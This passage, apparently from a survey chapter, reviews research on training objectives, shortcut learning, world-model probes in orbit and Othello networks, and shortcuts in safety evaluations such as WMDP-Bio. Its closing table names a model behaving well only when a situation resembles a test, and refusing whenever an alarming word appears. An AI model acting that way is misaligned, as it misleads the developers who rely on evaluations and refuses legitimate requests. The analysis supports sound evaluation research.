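| 2 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 10.4% |
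| 20 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

Writing the path backwards solves the problem because every step then has only one possible answer. This shows that the network can follow connections and that the graph isn't too complicated for it. It doesn't teach the model to look ahead, since the reversed task doesn't require that.

Hiding the earlier answers is the more informative fix. The researchers replaced them with a meaningless symbol, so the model couldn't copy them and had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. It learned the last nodes first and then the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was working backwards from the target. But the method is unreliable, failing on graphs with 20 arms and on paths with 20 nodes. The two smaller models, which had no earlier pretraining, failed on almost every graph.

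In the last column, the model had to predict only the first node, so it had nothing to copy, but it still did no better than guessing. Copying therefore doesn't seem to interfere directly with learning the first choice. More likely, it keeps the rest of the path from helping the model learn to look ahead.

### How far the star graph generalizes

Frydenlund confirmed the failure but disputed its cause, finding that a small model could learn the task with teacher forcing if the prompt presented the graph differently. When the prompt kept each arm's connections together and in order, the model learned graphs with two arms in all 11 training runs, but graphs with five arms in only one. When the prompt also put the start and target before the graph, so that a model reading from left to right had both available while processing the graph, every run succeeded on graphs with up to five arms.

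These results show that a model trained on next-token prediction can learn the task. But keeping the arms in order may introduce another shortcut. The arms in an experiment all have the same length, so the first node is always a fixed number of tokens before the target. In "4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7", for example, the second 8 is four tokens before the 7. A model could learn to look back four tokens without following any connections. Shuffling the connections prevents this, and when they were shuffled, putting the question first didn't help.

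It is unclear how much this failure matters for large language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it could affect fiction, where an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that set it up. They didn't test this or try very large models, and they say they don't know whether the failure extends to ordinary text. In their experiments, hiding earlier answers also helped a small model learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, so the problem isn't limited to graphs. A model that reasons in writing might avoid it by working backwards from the target before answering, which would turn the hard first step into several easy ones.

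### Predicting several tokens at once

If copying from the previous answer is the problem, training could require the model to predict tokens further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the network has k outputs, and each one predicts a different upcoming token from the same text:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where m runs from 1 to k and pₘ is the probability from the output that looks m tokens ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. In Frydenlund's example, a model with k = 2 has to predict both 8 and 2 after seeing only the first "4". It can't get the 2 by copying, because it hasn't seen the 8.

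Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small models to predict more than one token ahead. The models still generated one token at a time when tested, so any difference came from training. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data, while those trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples.

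To test whether multi-token prediction helps only because it prevents copying, they then used graphs that branch at every node along the way, so that knowing the previous node isn't enough to find the next one. Next-token prediction now improved with more data and larger models. This makes sense because choices near the target require less looking ahead and may prepare the model for the harder ones. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so preventing copying can't be its only advantage.

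Huang and colleagues traced the source of the remaining advantage in a simplified two-layer network, using paths of only three nodes. In these paths, the second token ahead is the target, which is in the prompt. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to find the target, and the second layer can then learn to find the node that leads there. With next-token prediction, both layers must learn their parts at the same time from a single prediction. They saw similar patterns in a standard eight-layer network.

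The benefit varied greatly between two other planning tasks. In one, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 87.5% when the model learned to predict seven tokens. In the other, Countdown, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Both tasks seem to require planning, so whether a task requires planning doesn't by itself predict how much the method helps.

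Predicting tokens further ahead also makes the training task harder. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) propose an easier task to add to next-token prediction. The model ranks tokens by how soon they will appear, without predicting their exact positions. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of star graph.

| Training objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
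|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Two tokens | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Four tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Next token and order of upcoming tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.1% scores are far below the 20% expected from choosing an arm at random. Those models failed at more than the first choice, because they hadn't learned to follow an arm.

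Success on star graphs poorly predicted performance on ordinary benchmarks. Zuhri and colleagues pretrained models with 7 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens of web text. The model that predicted four tokens did slightly worse than the next-token model on most benchmarks, including HellaSwag (65.9% against 67.4%). The model that also ranked upcoming tokens scored 68.7% on HellaSwag and about the same as the next-token model on MMLU (39.7% against 39.5%). It did clearly better on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions (30.9% against 24.3%), but slightly worse on MATH after further training on mathematics.

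An objective can therefore fix a complete failure on one task and make little difference elsewhere. Perhaps these benchmarks rarely require looking ahead, or web text gives next-token models enough other chances to learn it. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) explains that ordinary transformers plan reliably on paths they have seen in training but have trouble combining them into new ones, and it explores whether predicting several tokens also helps with this separate weakness.

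### Adjusting the objective to a benchmark

Developers can also change what counts as the right prediction. In *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback*, Ke and Fanti (2026) used a second, smaller network to give part of the credit to plausible tokens other than the actual next token. They trained this network to choose targets that would improve the main model's performance on 1,024 practice problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, but never trained the main model directly on those problems.

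A Qwen model with half a billion parameters solved 29.6% of GSM8K's test problems after training on mathematical text with the modified objective, compared with 22.2% after the same training time with the ordinary objective. This result comes from a single run, and the gains were smaller for larger models. Ke and Fanti checked for contamination and for harm to other abilities and found that neither explained the result.

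The practice problems and the test both come from GSM8K, so the objective could have favored that benchmark's style of solution as well as better arithmetic. Giving both models equal practice on GSM8K before the test would help distinguish these two effects.

If a researcher trains one model on each pretraining objective and only one of them learns a skill, the difference could be luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Pythia models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. The models had a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, but at very different points in training.

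### Starting with abstract data

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) began pretraining small language models on sequences of stack operations instead of language. A stack is a type of memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. For example, a sequence might add A, add B, remove an item and add C. The removal takes away B, so the model has to predict that A and C are left, which requires keeping track of the stack's contents through the whole sequence.

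This warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the pretraining on web text that followed. Shinnick and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on questions that take several steps to answer, such as identifying a film's director and then finding where that person was born. They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100.

On MuSiQue, a benchmark designed to prevent models from skipping steps, the warm-up raised the score of a model with 135 million parameters by 3.9 points, while its loss on ordinary text stayed about the same. A model with 360 million parameters also improved on MuSiQue, although its loss was slightly worse. Someone who used language loss to choose between training with and without the warm-up would have missed the improvement in the smaller model and picked the larger model that scored lower on MuSiQue.

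Familiarity with the test format does not easily explain the improvement. The stack sequences contain no questions, answer options or English sentences, and the models with and without the warm-up had the same practice on 20,000 questions before the test. The warm-up also helped mostly on questions where each step depends on the one before, and it did not consistently improve results on questions that require comparing or combining separate facts.

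Shinnick and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Any abstract training might help.** They kept the same sequences but changed the memory to a queue, where the first item added is the first one removed. In the earlier example, B and C are then left instead of A and C. Models with this warm-up had a similar language loss but did worse on the questions than models with no warm-up.
- **The warm-up might only give the network's weights a better size.** On an artificial task that involves following a chain of connections, random weights with the same average and spread helped a little, but much less than the trained weights.
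- **The timing might not matter.** The same stack training helped less in the middle of pretraining and not at all afterwards. When it came first, the benefit was still there after billions of tokens of web text.

The stack and queue results are the most interesting, because the two tasks look almost identical and both require the model to keep track of a memory. Shinnick and colleagues don't explain what the network learns from one but not the other. Until someone does, it will be hard to predict which abstract tasks would help with a given skill. The models are very small by current standards, and a gain of 3.9 points could shrink in models that already answer such questions well.

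### When the training data contains the shortcut

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better training method, applied after pretraining, would make a model ignore shortcuts in its data. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question describes people moving an object and leaving the room, then asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks the object is.

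They first audited eight theory-of-mind datasets. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might give the right answers, wrote each rule as a program, and flagged any that scored at least 20 percentage points higher than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also measured how well features such as the length of an option predicted the answer. Four of the eight datasets failed the audit. On one of them, Hi-ToM, the rule was to name the object's location when the outermost person in the chain of beliefs left the scene. This rule was right 95% of the time, and 99% on the questions with the longest chains.

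Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen models on ExploreToM, another dataset that failed the audit. Supervised training taught the models to reproduce the right answers. Reinforcement training rewarded them for right answers in the required format, with or without written reasoning. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training on ExploreToM | Accuracy on ExploreToM | Accuracy on Hi-ToM |
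|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, without written reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three methods gave the model excellent scores on the dataset it was trained on and made it worse on the other one. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so some of the drop could come from the model applying ExploreToM's shortcut where a different one works. But a model that had learned to reason about beliefs should have improved on both datasets.

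The shortcuts also hid a real difference between the training methods. On OpenToM, which passed the audit, reinforcement training with written reasoning reached 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for supervised training and 78.7% for reinforcement training without written reasoning. On ExploreToM, the order was reversed, but less than two points separated the methods, so those results alone would have given a developer no reason to have the model reason in writing.

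OpenToM may contain shortcuts that the audit missed, since it covered only the rules that the language model suggested. But the results on ExploreToM are easy to explain, because both supervised and reinforcement training judged the model only by its final answer and format. Neither penalized a rule that gave the right answer without reasoning about beliefs.

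## Tests of whether a model learned the system behind its data

A planet's path follows from the law of gravity, and the position in a board game follows from the rules and the moves so far. A model that predicts such data well may have learned the system behind it, or other rules that happen to give the same predictions. Loss doesn't always distinguish these cases, so researchers give the model a new task that depends on the same system, or look for traces of the system inside the network. They often use simulated data because then they know which system produced it.

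### The inductive bias probe

A few examples fit many different rules, so a learner has to favor some rules over others. That tendency is its inductive bias, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use it to infer what a model has learned. Someone who understands gravity will generalize from a handful of force measurements differently from someone who has only memorized the shapes of orbits. Their inductive bias probe has five steps:

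1. Choose a system that the model might have learned and define its state, the facts that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. If the number of states is limited, give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset. Vafa and colleagues use 100 datasets of 100 examples.
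4. Give every copy the same new inputs and record the answers.
5. Check whether the answers depend on the state.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a small dataset leaves the labels of some states open. It compares the answers to pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures whether a model gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs with different states. Both are needed because a model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB.

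One of the test systems is a marker on a line of up to five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. If eight of ten fine-tuned copies give the two sequences the same answer, R-IB for this pair is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random answers.

A second comparison pairs the first sequence with "right, right, stay", which ends at position 3. Both begin with the same two moves, so a model that compares sequences token by token may treat them alike. If nine of the ten copies give both sequences the same answer, D-IB is 0.1. A perfect learner would average 0.5, since two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, the scores in this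 example would be 0.6 and 0.2.

Five types of network, each pretrained to predict the next move, chose legal moves every time on the five-position line. Their R-IB ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for the LSTM, an older recurrent network. The same networks without pretraining scored 0.24 to 0.46, so pretraining had taught them something about position. But the pretrained networks' scores were well short of 1 and fell as the line got longer, although the rule only requires adding and subtracting 1.

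### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For a harder test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Planets move so little between observations that, judging by the published errors, a rule that always predicts the previous position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's for the next step, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

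The system behind these orbits is Newton's law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When Vafa and colleagues applied the probe, the fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

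They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. Its predictions were poor, so they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the predictions followed. The search returned five different formulas on five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the search was run on the predictions of a simple method that received the true state, it found the correct law on all five samples.

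Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it didn't use Newton's law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model's predictions, and a formula search on inaccurate predictions can return a different meaningless formula each time, even if the errors follow no law.

The comparison with the simple method is also uneven, because the simple method was given each planet's mass. The transformer couldn't work out the mass from the positions, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force measurements from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does carry information about their masses.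 The search again returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

### Othello boards and legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between the player's own. Vafa and colleagues pretrained networks on 20 million games, each written only as a list of the squares played. The networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time. The table compares the pretrained networks' probe scores with those of networks fine-tuned from random weights. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like recurrent networks, update an internal summary as they read.

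| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart. Four of them became more consistent about identical boards, but the transformer did not.

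Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, which can be the same even when several discs differ. They therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different ones, where it scored 0.63. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

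This makes sense because the training task requires only the legal moves at each step. A disc that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them ten moves later, but a transformer can work out its color then from the earlier moves. Grouping boards by their legal moves is therefore enough to predict moves, but not to answer questions such as which player has more discs.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to judge which color had more discs, whether black had more in the top or bottom half, and whether black had more along the edges. Every pretrained network did better on all three tasks than its counterpart without pretraining. On the first task, the transformer's accuracy was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without, even though pretraining hadn't improved its probe scores. This suggests that it had learned something useful about the board despite its low probe scores.

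Vafa and colleagues also say that networks with better probe scores do better on these new tasks, and they report unsigned correlations of 0.46 to 0.97. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives almost the same sizes, but networks with a higher ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB were less accurate. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result because its ratio is about 23 and no other network's exceeds 5. The data don't support using the ratio to predict which network will adapt best.

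The probe scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58. All the Othello inputs came from 210 versions of a ten-move opening, so the scores may not apply to later positions.

### Changing the inputs and the attention window

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the transformer's failure in the orbit experiment to how it received its data, so the experiment may be weaker evidence than it seems that next-token prediction doesn't teach physical laws. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Each token starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together.

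Liu and colleagues used a weighted sum to try to recover each bin's position from the list of numbers the trained transformer uses to represent it, with an R² of about 0.86. In the recovered positions, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds, which preserved the rough direction from the sun but little detail. A network can't calculate distances precisely from such rough positions, and the force depends on the square of the distance.

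In smaller experiments with points on a wave, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At the scale of the original experiment, adding data helped less than the formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simulated orbits with three changes:

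- **Continuous inputs.** The network receives and predicts coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it doesn't have to learn a map.
- **Noisy contexts.** During training, the researchers add random noise to the earlier positions. Without it, small errors build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better, but with noise, continuous coordinates did better at every amount of data tested.
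- **A short attention window.** The network sees only the last two positions instead of 100.

They tested what the networks had learned with linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity trained to predict some quantity. The networks with continuous inputs and noise gave these results:

| Attention window | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
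| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long window, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. With two positions, there is too little of the curve to fit well. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

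x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + aΔt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network has to supply the acceleration a, which depends on the force.

All these networks were trained to predict the next position, so prediction training can't be the only reason the original transformer failed. The input coding and the window length must also matter. Frydenlund's experiments on star graphs support this, since rearranging the prompt let a small transformer learn a task it had failed.

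The objective still affects the result. The long window gave more accurate predictions than the short one, so a developer choosing between them by prediction error would pick the network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues got a network that calculates forces by shortening the window, which they knew to do because they already knew the law. Their switch to continuous coordinates also changed the loss from cross-entropy to squared error, so they didn't hold the objective completely fixed.

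Fitting ellipses relies on a real regularity in the orbits, unlike picking the longest answer on a test. But it would fail if a passing star disturbed the orbit, whereas the law of gravity would still apply. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a case. Their orbits were also simpler than the original ones, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They used readouts instead of the inductive bias probe, so their results don't show whether the network could learn to predict forces from a few examples.

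### When fine-tuning changes what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the probe because fine-tuning can erase the knowledge the probe is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear readout without changing the network. Across 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A readout from the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network must have computed something useful.

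They then looked at the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most. Speed and distance from the sun had become harder to read from them, while mass was as easy to read as before. The fine-tuning data may have caused this, because every star in it had the same mass, whereas star masses in the pretraining data varied widely.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. A network trained on simulated supernova explosions predicted them badly, and a readout of the gas's energy correlated only about 0.2 with the true value. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. The network probably learned to estimate energy during the fine-tuning used to test it.

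These results make low probe scores harder to interpret, but they don't show that the orbit transformer had learned Newton's law. The readout's force predictions were off by 24.5% on average. A formula search on those predictions found a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that also depended on distance and the sun's mass. A network that represents distance fairly well could produce much of this result without representing force.

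Internò and colleagues also use a different kind of test. Their readout shows that information is present in the model, while Vafa and colleagues' probe shows whether the model uses that information to learn a new task. If a small, narrow dataset is enough to make the transformer lose track of distance, the distance information it learned in pretraining wasn't much help in adapting to that dataset.

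### Board positions inside Othello networks

Readouts give a much more favorable picture of Othello networks than the probe does. The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that researchers who study the insides of networks now usually define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. By that definition, a network can have a world model of Othello and still not use it on new tasks.

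The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they trained separate classifiers to recover the board from the network's internal activity, then altered that activity so that the classifiers' output showed a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence than recovering the board alone, because it shows that the network uses the board information to predict moves.

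These classifiers were nonlinear, so they might have worked out part of the board themselves, which a linear readout is much less able to do. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), linear readouts in the original study identified 76% to 79% of squares correctly when the options were black, white and empty. Later researchers found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, the same kind of readout reaches 99%.

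An accuracy of 99% needs a baseline, since a readout can get many squares right from the list of moves alone. *How High Is 0.6?* uses a board on which no disc ever flips as the baseline. The linear readout closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the network must be tracking flips.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* finds that the network works out the state of the board using many rules that each apply to a few squares. For example, when a player moves to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "opponent's disc". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The paper also finds 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, a group of disc patterns that make a particular move legal.

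The network may have few alternatives to these heuristics, even if the word suggests shortcuts. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers. One reader of the study commented that even an exact algorithm would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran all its steps in parallel. Testing the network on unusual positions would give better evidence, because rules that are only usually right should fail more often there. Its top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time, but that figure comes from games like those in its training data.

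### Heuristics in arithmetic

Language models seem to do simple arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the answer, such as a range of values or a remainder. For 47 + 36, if one group of neurons raises the scores of answers between 80 and 89, and another raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 10, 83 scores highest, although no neuron has added the numbers.

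These rules could be tied to a format, working for "47 + 36 =" but not for a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer. The formats overlapped most among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer. The shared neurons also responded to the same kinds of patterns in all three formats.

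Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from how the format activates a shared set of neurons, not from separate sets for each format. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the overlap is, because the neurons are in the later layers, where the answer may already be available, and copying their activity may just carry it over.

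Still, the overlap shows that a model can rely on heuristics without relying on the test format. If the same rules produce correct sums in symbols, stories and code, they meet part of the definition of competence. These experiments used only numbers from 0 to 999, which the models read as single tokens, so the rules may still fail on larger numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that exact calculation and heuristics may also coexist in the same model.

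### Why a model may not use information it contains

Researchers train a readout to find one quantity wherever it appears in a network's activity. The network's later layers, however, learned to use only information that helped with the training task, in the form and place where it usually appeared. Information that a researcher can easily extract may therefore have no effect on the model's answer.

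In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an unrelated word to each position on a hidden grid. They gave language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters a long list of these words, produced by moving randomly between neighboring positions. As the list got longer, the models' internal activity came to resemble the grid, with similar activity for words at neighboring positions.

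The models could continue the list when it was part of their own unfinished response. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer with the next word. The internal map was equally good in both cases, so how well the models could use it depended only on the layout of the conversation.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of the same models got more than 75% right, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The models had represented the grid while reading the original list, but their activity for the example words encoded it less accurately, so much of the information they needed to apply the rule was missing there.

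In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved puzzles before the question, each with its own assignment of words to positions. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families but did not make the internal map easier to read. The map's location did change, so a readout trained on activity with solved puzzles in the prompt failed on activity without them.

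To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the models' activity and compared the effect with erasing an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map did more damage when the prompt included solved puzzles, so the models relied on it more in that case, though still only partly. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words.

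A model may also represent the current state correctly without representing how it changes. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied AI systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Some systems performed well even though their internal predictions quickly diverged from what happened. The researchers removed one system's reward-trained parts and made it plan with its predictions alone. When the system had learned from images, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three machines. Other parts of the system had made up for the prediction errors, so good performance didn't require an accurate internal simulation.

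### From single-domain networks to language models

The orbit and Othello networks are poor stand-ins for large language models. The orbit transformer was trained only on positions. It had no tides, falling objects or physics lessons to predict, so representing force wouldn't have helped it with any other task. Web text covers all of these, along with Newton's law. A language model might therefore learn about gravity from text even if it couldn't discover the law from coordinates.

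The successes may not carry over to language models either. An Othello network is trained on millions of complete games played by the same few rules, and the next move always depends on the board. Web text covers most subjects much less thoroughly and contains mistakes, and its writers leave out many of the facts that determine what happens next. An Othello network can track the board almost perfectly, which is good evidence that prediction training can teach a hidden state, but we can't infer from it how often this happens with ordinary text.

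Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed to recognize that it applied. Such a failure is a limitation, since users don't always name the relevant law, but it differs from never having learned the law.

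The 2026 studies of grids and arithmetic address the question more directly because they examine language models pretrained on ordinary text. Naganna and colleagues used base models, as did Matsutani and colleagues in their main experiments, so later training can't explain their findings. But their largest base models had 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial. Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grid task. Both models had some success when the words were arranged along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Stronger models have since replaced them, and outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of such models to see whether one that fails lacks a map or has one it doesn't use.

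## Shortcuts in safety evaluations

A misleading score on an ordinary benchmark gives people a wrong idea of which model is better. On a safety evaluation, it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. The mistake a shortcut causes depends on what the evaluation measures.

| What the evaluation measures | Result that looks safe | Possible shortcut | How the shortcut misleads |
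|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Low score | Picking the longest option | An ignorant model looks dangerous |
| Truthfulness | High score | Preferring answers that begin with "No" | A careless model looks truthful |
| Refusal of harmful requests | High score | Refusing whenever an alarming word appears | A crude model looks careful |
| Conduct in risky situations | Good conduct | Behaving well when the situation resembles a test | An unsafe model looks safe |

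An unfamiliar format can also make a model seem safer than it is. A model that knows hazardous facts but handles lettered options badly will score low on a test of those facts. Making such a test harder makes every model look safer, so it is not a cautious choice.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to weapons. The facts it covers are harmless, but a model that can supply them may also be able to supply dangerous ones, so a low score is reassuring. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether filtering such topics out of pretraining data keeps a model from learning about them. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A strong filter dropped documents that contained terms from a blocklist, about 8% to 9% of them. A weak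 filter did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last stage it restored documents that a classifier labeled harmless.

To interpret scores on WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues had to know how well a model could do without the knowledge it tests. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. When they gave three open models the answer options without the questions, the models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Memorization probably doesn't explain this, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP's release.

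All three models correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If they had guessed at random, they would all have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 aside and treated the other 868 as the better test.

| Pretraining data | All 1,273 questions | 405 flagged questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
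| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Corrected for guessing, the filtered models' scores are 0.20 and 0.22 in the first column but only 0.13 and 0.12 on the 868 remaining questions. A reader who saw only the first column could therefore overestimate how much of the knowledge the models had kept.

However, removing biology from the pretraining data lowered the score on the flagged questions by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, so these questions measure more than test-taking. A model may normally answer a question from knowledge even if it could answer it from the options alone. Discarding such questions can also bias scores on the rest downward, as it did on the image benchmarks.

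O'Brien and colleagues also used cloze scoring, after dropping 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with the option "Both A and C". On the other 1,076 questions, the unfiltered model scored 36.34% and the filtered models scored at about chance. The filtered models' remaining advantage over chance on lettered questions may therefore come from cues that the audit missed.

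But cloze scoring can also miss knowledge that a model has, so a chance-level cloze score is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, beat the unfiltered model by 9 points on the 868 lettered questions, yet scored almost the same on the cloze version (36.15% against 36.34%).

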